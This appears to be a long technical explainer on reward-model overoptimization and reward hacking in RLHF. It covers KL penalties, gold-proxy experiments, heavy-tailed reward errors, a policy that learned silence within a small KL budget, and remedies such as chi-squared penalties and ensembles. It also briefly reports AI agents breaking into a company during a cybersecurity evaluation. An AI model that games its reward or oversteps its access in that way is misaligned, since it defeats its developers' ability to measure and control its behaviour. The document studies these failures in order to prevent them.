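Khatri and colleagues tested the method by continuing runs past the part used to fit the curve. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, and every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two methods may be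 due to chance.

One study found that a plateau can reflect the training method as much as the model. Calculating the last layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised the fitted performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who saw the lower-precision run level off might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned all it could.

Short runs can also favour the wrong method. Small batches sometimes looked better early on, but larger ones overtook them as compute grew. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate.

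These curves predict only the reward on new problems, because the held-out problems use the same check for correctness as training does. In mathematics, that reward may be close to an independent measure of quality, since a correct answer is much of what a user wants, but this can't be assumed for a reward model's score on a chat response. Even in mathematics, runs with small batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while their held-out pass rate kept rising, so the curve would have supported continuing those runs.

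The curve also can't predict that more training will make a model worse, or that training will collapse, because it always rises when its ceiling is above its starting point. Some of the methods that Khatri and colleagues tried did become unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

Cheng and colleagues derive this kind of curve and a simpler one from a model of training in which the policy learns to choose among strategies it already has. On the simpler curve, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. Their proofs show only that each curve is a good approximation over part of a run. The choice of curve matters when a developer extrapolates. In the example above, a straight line through the first two rows would predict 66.7% at 80,000 GPU-hours, which is above the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues also used fitted curves to predict later training, and the reliability of the predictions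 varied with the mixture of training problems and the kind of task.

### Stopping a run for safety

Developers sometimes stop training for reasons unrelated to the score. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI proposed that before such runs continue, developers make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

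## How quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference model

Researchers have compared policies at many KL divergences from the reference model. As the divergence grows, quality usually rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

### A test with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several summarization policies against the same reward model, each with a different KL penalty coefficient β. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the labelers' ratings fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

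At a KL divergence of 250 nats, nearly all of the policy's sampled summaries follow one template. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with "pls halp". It used almost the same words for a post about someone who wanted to learn gymnastics. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

Another test from the same project suggests where the pleas for help came from. The researchers took human-written summaries of embarrassing stories, none of which needed advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the same size as the one used to train these policies, scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time.

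Reward models can also become less accurate well before the text degenerates. The project's larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the final policy, which was 14 nats away. But labelers also agreed with one another less often, 60.4% of the time instead of 70.8%, so part of the drop probably came from harder comparisons.

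Each policy in the main experiment came from a separate run with its own β, so the results show how quality varies with distance across finished runs. Quality might vary differently with distance during a single run.

### Why the score rises with the square root of KL divergence

The Anthropic researchers who checked their policies with a second preference model also plotted the training score against KL divergence. The score rose almost linearly with the square root of the divergence, so a policy had to move about four times as far in nats to double its gain in score.

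Near the starting policy, the reward score can rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence is zero at the start and can't go lower, so a small change to the policy raises it only in proportion to the square of the change. The starting policy has not been optimised for the reward, so a small change in the right direction raises the score in proportion to the change itself.

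The bread question shows the same pattern. The fuller answer scores 1 and the short answer scores 0. The reference model gives the fuller answer with probability 0.20.

| Probability of the fuller answer | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.00031 |
| 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.00122 |

The second step doubles the gain and roughly quadruples the divergence. In real runs the divergence reaches tens of nats, but 50 nats spread over a 200-token response is only 0.25 nats per token.

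The best-policy formula gives the same relation over longer distances if scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is s, the best policy for any β raises the average score by s√(2 × KL). Actual runs may not follow this curve, because a policy in training is usually not the best one for its KL divergence.

The Anthropic researchers speculated that as long as the relation holds, training may only be making the model favour behaviours it already has, and that a departure from the line might mean the model is learning new ones. They did not test this. The relation also describes only the score that training optimises, so it can't show when true quality starts to fall.

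### Replacing the human judges with a model

Measuring that fall precisely takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human preferences.

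They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. They set the starting policy's gold reward to zero and scaled gold scores to a variance of one.

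Some experiments used PPO, with no KL penalty except in tests of the penalty itself. Others used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy reward model scores highest.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of only 12 million parameters choosing the answer:

| Responses drawn | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
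|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, because adding samples cannot lower the maximum. The gold score varies erratically on a single question, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

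Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In both formulas below, R is the average gold reward, and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In each formula, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the gain is lost. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and R at that peak equals b·d.

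The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Suppose two reward models both have a = 0.6 in the reinforcement learning formula, but b is 0.20 for one and 0.25 for the other. With the first, gold reward peaks at d = e² = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. With the second, it peaks at d = e^1.4 = 4.1, or about 16 nats. Increasing b by a quarter lowers the KL divergence at the peak by 70%.

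The number of steps needed to reach these distances depends on how fast the policy moves. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This would be expected if successive updates pushed the policy in a similar direction, because the total change would then grow in proportion to the number of updates, and KL divergence would grow with the square of that change.

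If d grows by 1 every 100 updates, the invented reward models give these results:

| Updates | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.20 | Gold reward, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| 740 | 55 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| 1,400 | 196 | 1.01 | −0.84 |

The best stopping point falls from about 740 updates with the first reward model to about 405 with the second. A developer who used 740 updates with both would lose more than a quarter of the gain available with the second. After 1,400 updates, the second policy would be worse than the untrained policy, while the first would still be much better than the untrained policy. A step count that works well for one reward model therefore may not work well for another, even if the learning rate, batch size and prompts stay the same.

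### What changes the curves

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak formula therefore implies that a larger reward model allows a longer run and a higher gold reward.

More preference data also helped, though its effect on a and b was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

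Policy size had less effect on where quality peaked. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. They tested only two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range of sizes.

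They also tried to explain a and b using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the gold score would then rise by only half as much as the proxy score. This kind of noise reduces the gain, but it can't make the gold score fall.

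Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and so most of b, to the policy producing text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. Other errors, including heavy-tailed ones, could also produce a fall, so the shape of the curve doesn't establish the cause.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of retraining the reward model. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is:

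R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a at 0.6, b at 0.25 and d at 4.1, four stages would raise the gold reward from about 1.0 to 2.4. The second figure is probably too high. The formula exaggerates the slope near the starting policy, so it predicts unlimited gains as the number of stages, k, grows. Gao and colleagues say that it must break down below some minimum distance per stage.

### The penalty compared with early stopping

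Gao and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning runs with several values of β. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had about the same gold reward as the unpenalised ones. The penalty made the policy settle at a particular KL divergence, but stopping an unpenalised run there would have given about the same gold reward.

In this experiment, penalised policies scored higher on the proxy at a given KL divergence but no higher on the gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was larger. This fits the earlier three-response example, in which a stopped policy and a penalised one had the same KL divergence but different probabilities.

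A reader questioned this result in the comments on *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a LessWrong post about the paper. If the proxy were nearly perfect, the reader pointed out, any improvement in proxy score at a given distance would have to raise the gold score too. The equivalence with early stopping should therefore fail for a good enough reward model.

The researchers had no firm explanation, but one guessed that penalised runs need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that the policy exploits the proxy further during those extra steps. If so, the higher proxy score might disappear with a better reward model, leaving no difference between the two methods. They had not directly compared the policies from stopped and penalised runs to see whether they had learned similar behaviour.

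Gao and colleagues were also less confident in this result than in the others. They warned that it may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters and said they had seen other settings behave differently, although the result had also reappeared in other environments. PPO's limits on each update also slow the growth of KL divergence, and these limits seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though the researchers did not know why.

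Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though the run may take more steps to reach it. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit, and a wider gap between proxy and gold reward scores. Their experiment is too narrow to settle the question for other algorithms and reward models, but it gives developers reason not to assume that a penalised run is safer than an unpenalised one stopped at the same KL divergence.

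### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

The same number of nats can represent very different amounts of optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n, provided no two responses have the same score:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For any response, F is the probability that a random response from the original model has a proxy score no higher. Choosing the best of n multiplies the response's probability by n·F^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must score no higher. The log ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log F. Log F averages −1/n over the chosen responses, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence.

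| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Best-of-n sampling would need about 2 × 10²⁴ responses per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 55 nats from the reference model. PPO can reach the same divergence in an ordinary run without searching anywhere near that many responses.

Some changes increase the KL divergence from the reference model without improving the answer. Suppose the reference model begins 1% of its responses with "Certainly", and a policy learns to begin all of them that way. This habit alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, slightly more than best-of-256 sampling does, even if it doesn't make the responses any better. A small, targeted change to a behaviour that matters can have a much larger effect for the same number of nats.

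Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. The methods looked more alike at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold rewards, but later reached a higher peak gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had found that labelers judged summaries from the two methods to be similar in quality at the same average reward, though the PPO policies were further from the supervised model.

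KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of the same method. A developer who finds that quality peaks at 20 nats with PPO can use that figure to guide the next PPO run with the same reward model and response lengths, but not to choose how many responses to draw in best-of-n sampling.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-style models and 2022 training methods, so later experiments are needed to show whether their curves apply more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the same pattern appears in direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, none of which needs a separate reward model.

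"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" compares three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarize Reddit posts. Each method was tested with seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest was more resistant to this decline, especially with IPO, which penalizes the model for separating the preferred and rejected responses by more than a chosen margin.

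Overoptimization also began early in these runs. With weaker constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models typically did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Training for the usual single pass through the dataset would have missed the best checkpoint. The loss and the models' accuracy at predicting which response people preferred were both only weakly related to the win rate, so neither was a reliable way to detect the decline.

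The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted the DPO-style results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula, and it has the same shape as the best-of-n formula. The experiment therefore supports the rise and fall in quality and the use of d, but not the particular logarithmic form.

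### How preference data limits the useful distance

The 2022 formulas left open the role of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the greatest possible gain in true reward depends on whichever is smaller, the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of M, the number of preference comparisons.

Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It proves this upper limit:

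gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part matches the square-root relation for normally distributed scores. The data part follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. At best, a policy can pick the relevant response with the highest reward among those compared, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows no faster than the square root of log N.

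If every response were relevant to every prompt, so that p = 1, the formula would give these limits:

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL divergence (nats) | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 nats to the useful distance from the reference model. Collecting a hundred times as many raises the greatest possible gain by about 24%. Moving the policy beyond the useful distance brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimization.

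The researchers tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It also held when they added noise to the labels.

These results support the square-root relation on much newer models and give a clearer account of preference data than Gao and colleagues could. They don't provide a KL target for PPO, though, because the experiments used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which reweights the original model's responses by their proxy scores. PPO typically uses many more nats for the same improvement, so a limit of 13 nats could stop a PPO run far too soon. The theory gives an upper bound on the gain but does not predict how quickly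 quality falls after the peak.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still uses a gold model and explains that a small proxy imitates a large gold model roughly as a large reward model imitates human judgment, which is more complex still. This analogy lets researchers measure overoptimization cheaply, but it assumes that the gap between the proxy and the gold model behaves like the gap between a reward model and human judgment.

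The proxy and the gold model may share mistakes, as the two preference models in the split-data test could. In that case, the experiment would underestimate overoptimization and place the peak too late.

On the riddle, the gold model scored "A pothole" above "A sponge", the usual answer. The gold model is also a learned reward model, and it may become less reliable as the policy's text becomes less like its training data. Part of the measured curve at large KL divergences could therefore reflect the gold model's errors.

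A gold model also can't capture the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. Labelers sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they asked, and a model trained on their choices learns the same preference. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn against extrapolating their curves to systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, since the models they tested were too weak to do so.

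Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the summaries directly, which avoids the first two problems. Their comparisons confirm that quality can rise and then fall, but cover one task and one reward model and include too few policies to test the exact shape of the curve.

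## When a small KL divergence does not prevent reward hacking

KL divergence is an average over a policy's responses, so it can stay low while a few responses change enormously. The policy can use those few responses for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not want. A policy is therefore not necessarily safe when its KL divergence is well below the value at which the curves measured by Gao and colleagues peak.

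### One response in a hundred

Suppose the reference model produces a certain worthless response with probability e^−50, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The reward model scores ordinary responses at about 0 but mistakenly scores this one at 1,000. Suppose also that a policy produces this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model.

- Worthless response: 0.01 × log(0.01 / e^−50) = 0.01 × 45.4 = 0.454
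- All other responses: 0.99 × log 0.99 = −0.010

The KL divergence is 0.44 nats, only slightly more than the 0.38 nats in the bread question, where the policy moved from one sensible answer towards another. The average reward rises by 10, and with β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.044 from that gain.

Someone who read 100 of this policy's responses would have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The log ratio is about −0.01 for nearly every response and 45.4 for the worthless one, so a developer who records the largest log ratio in each batch could notice a change that is hard to see in the average.

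Under any fixed β below 20, the best policy gives the worthless response more than half the time, not just 1% of the time. At the values of β developers normally use, its KL divergence is about 50 nats, which is easy to notice. The 1% case matters most when something other than a fixed β limits the divergence, such as a controller with a KL target or a rule that stops the run at a KL limit.

### What heavy tails do to the penalty

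*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns the example into a theorem. A distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than e^−at for every positive a. If rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, then for any M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

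The proof moves a small amount of probability onto responses that score above a threshold t, then raises t. The table shows this for two invented reward distributions. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^−t in the light-tailed one. The policy produces a response scoring above t with probability 10/t.

| Threshold t | Probability above t | KL divergence with the heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence with the light tail (nats) |
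|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row with the heavy tail and by 10 with the light one. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for this gain shrinks towards zero, because extreme rewards are common enough under the reference model that making them slightly more common adds little to the divergence. With the light tail, the KL divergence levels off at about 10 nats.

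The true value of the responses need not improve. If true value is light-tailed and the reward model's errors make the reward's tail heavy, the average true value approaches a level no higher than the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

They also prove that if the reward is true value plus an independent error, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The best-policy formula suggests why, because e^(reward/β) splits into one factor for true value and one for error. Since the two are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of true value, so the errors add to the KL divergence without making the responses worse.

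Kwa and colleagues illustrated the difference by simulating best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536. When the errors were normally distributed, true value kept rising with n. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, true value rose and then fell, usually starting to fall at an n between about 100 and 1,000. With the heaviest tail they tried, it never rose much above its starting level.

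### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They could not observe the errors directly, so they examined the rewards, reasoning that light-tailed rewards usually mean light-tailed errors.

The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret and included one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. However, a policy that starts from a chat model is unlikely to write random tokens.

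Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best one scored only a few points above typical text, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, whereas the worthless response that scored 1,000 gave a large gain at a small divergence. A stronger search might still find a sequence that is easier to exploit.

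These tests suggest that RLHF has so far avoided the heavy-tailed failure because its reward models rarely produce extreme scores, but they do not show that the KL penalty makes RLHF safe. The positive theorem also requires the reward model's errors to be independent of quality. If they were, light tails should have prevented the drops in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

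Even a modest dependence is enough to break the guarantee. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed with variance 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average have errors with variance 4 and mean zero, and all other responses have no error. The reward is therefore correct on average at every level of quality, yet nearly all the very highest scores go to mediocre responses with lucky errors. Selecting for ever higher scores cannot push average true value beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their assumptions lead to 1.)

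A reward with an upper limit rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 and the transformed score that Wang and colleagues used both have such a limit. But a limit can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its reward were clipped, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the reference model is itself an imitation

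Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers would like a policy to stay close to people they trust, but can only keep it close to a reference model that imitates people. Staying close to that model does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the people.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model of that person takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the person to the model is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model looks like a very good imitation. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model, but the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes the action that the person never takes. Training a model to predict text reduces only the divergence from the people to the model, so the divergence in the other direction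 can remain infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is widest in new situations. They study an idealised imitator that considers every program that could explain its training data and gives shorter programs more weight. If an event has never happened in the data, "this person behaves as usual" and "this person behaves as usual until the event, then maximises the reward" fit the data equally well. The second program is longer only by the code that describes the event and the search for high reward. The imitator must therefore give it some probability, so a policy can follow it with a limited KL divergence from the imitator.

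If the extra code took 30 bits, the imitator would give the second explanation at least about 2^−30 as much weight as the first. A policy that followed the second explanation would then have a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 21 nats over its whole lifetime. This bound does not depend on how trustworthy the people were. More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

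No real language model is such an imitator, so the researchers ran an experiment to test part of the argument in practice. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played a student, and a policy trained with PPO played a teacher. A separate classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Untuned Mixtral was also the reference model. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it was either too weak to stop a high-scoring strategy or strong enough to stop all learning. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget in each 256-token conversation.

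With a KL budget of 20 nats, or less than 0.08 nats per token, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then also sent empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, untuned Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher could not produce complete silence, but it still used most of its budget on silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged pairs of transcripts, preferred untuned Mixtral to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

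A policy within 10 nats of a model can do something the model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy in their experiment was further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. They did not measure this, and the reward had an obvious flaw, but the experiment shows that a policy's behaviour can change lastingly within a small KL budget.

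It also shows why the average KL divergence per token can mislead. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with a budget of 20.

One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of the trusted person that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the cautious imitator gives it 0, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, a policy within b nats of the cautious imitator is also within b nats of the trusted person. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator uses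 the remainder to ask for human help. A developer would have to choose how implausible a model must be before the imitator drops it. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

### Would training find such a policy?

These theorems prove that bad policies exist at a small KL divergence, but they don't prove that gradient training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

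A policy learns only from responses it samples. If the worthless response has a probability of e^−50, the policy would need about 5 × 10²¹ samples to produce it once, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million responses. Training could still reach a response this rare if more probable responses led towards it, each scoring higher than the last.

Kwa and colleagues tested PPO with a reward error that the policy could exploit gradually. They treated the score of a reward model based on Pythia 1B as the true value, then added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response used the word "the". A controller adjusted β to steer the KL divergence towards a target of 0.5. Partway through training, responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, they contained the word a huge number of times, and the reward exceeded a billion. Because each extra "the" could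 raise the reward, the policy didn't need to find an extreme response by luck.

This result is weaker evidence against a KL limit than it looks. The researchers don't report the final KL divergence, but a policy that produced text so full of one word was probably far more than 0.5 nats from the reference model. If so, the controller failed to hold the divergence near its target, and the result doesn't show that a policy can hack the reward while staying near that target. They also chose an extreme error, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

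The silent teacher is harder to dismiss because its KL budget was a hard limit and ordinary PPO found the strategy. Training could reach silence because Mixtral needed only a push at the start to stay silent. The defence of KL therefore works best against strange responses that training has no path to, and less well against simple habits that the reference model already shows occasionally.

### Penalising large ratios more heavily

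One repair replaces KL divergence with a measure that grows faster when a response becomes much more common than it was. In Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, this measure is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. For the policy that gives the worthless response 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.44, but the χ² divergence is about 5 × 10¹⁷, so a χ² penalty would outweigh any plausible gain in reward.

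Laidlaw and colleagues derive the penalty from an assumption about the reward. They call a proxy reward good if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the reference model's behaviour. Measuring every gain in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

If r is 0.9, the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, and χ² is 2, then the true reward must have risen by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If χ² were 6, the bound would be negative and no longer guarantee any increase. A bound based on correlation needs a penalty this severe because the worthless response is too rare under the reference model to affect r, no matter how wrong its score is.

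They tested the idea in RLHF with a large reward model standing in for true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. These are the median true rewards over five random seeds, each at its best coefficient:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty it was. The χ² policy beat the KL policy by 0.13, but the standard deviation across seeds was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for χ². This is moderate evidence that the χ² penalty makes training more consistent and weak evidence that it produces a better model.

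The developer must still choose the penalty's coefficient. The theorem suggests σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, but r depends on the true reward, which nobody can observe in a real run. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried a range of coefficients as well. A χ² penalty can also be hard to estimate from samples, because one rare response with a very large probability ratio can dominate the average.

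For models that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations that two policies reach, as well as their actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy took similar actions but let patients' glucose move far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations reached improved on the reference policy, while penalising differences in actions did not. The penalty on situations requires training another network to estimate those differences. The two penalties are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single response, but the choice between them could matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

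*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach and calculates the worst true reward a policy could have under such assumptions.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble of reward models addresses errors in the reward directly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. When the models disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong.

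Suppose four of the models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.5. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores:

| Method | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours the response that one model overrates, and the other two methods avoid it.

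Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies. In some experiments they also mislabeled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization for n up to 12,500. The ensembles scored up to about 30% higher on the gold model than single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when the training data included the wrong labels.

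With PPO, the cautious ensemble methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a β of 0.2, which lowered the policy's final score.

Using an ensemble requires developers to train several reward models and run all of them on every response. They also have to choose β, the ensemble size and, for the last method, the weight on the variance. Results improved noticeably from three models to four but little from four to five, and most reasonable weights worked well.

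Like the two preference models in the split-data test, the members of an ensemble can share mistakes, and the ensemble cannot detect those. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that several kinds of reward hacking persisted with ensembles for this reason. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they did not eliminate the problem. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute than the fine-tuning that Coste and colleagues relied on.

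Reward model ensembles need fewer computing resources when their members share most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work that adds several scoring heads to one model, and other work that gives each member its own small set of extra weights. One comparison found the second approach more effective against reward hacking. Members that share more of their weights may also share more of their mistakes.

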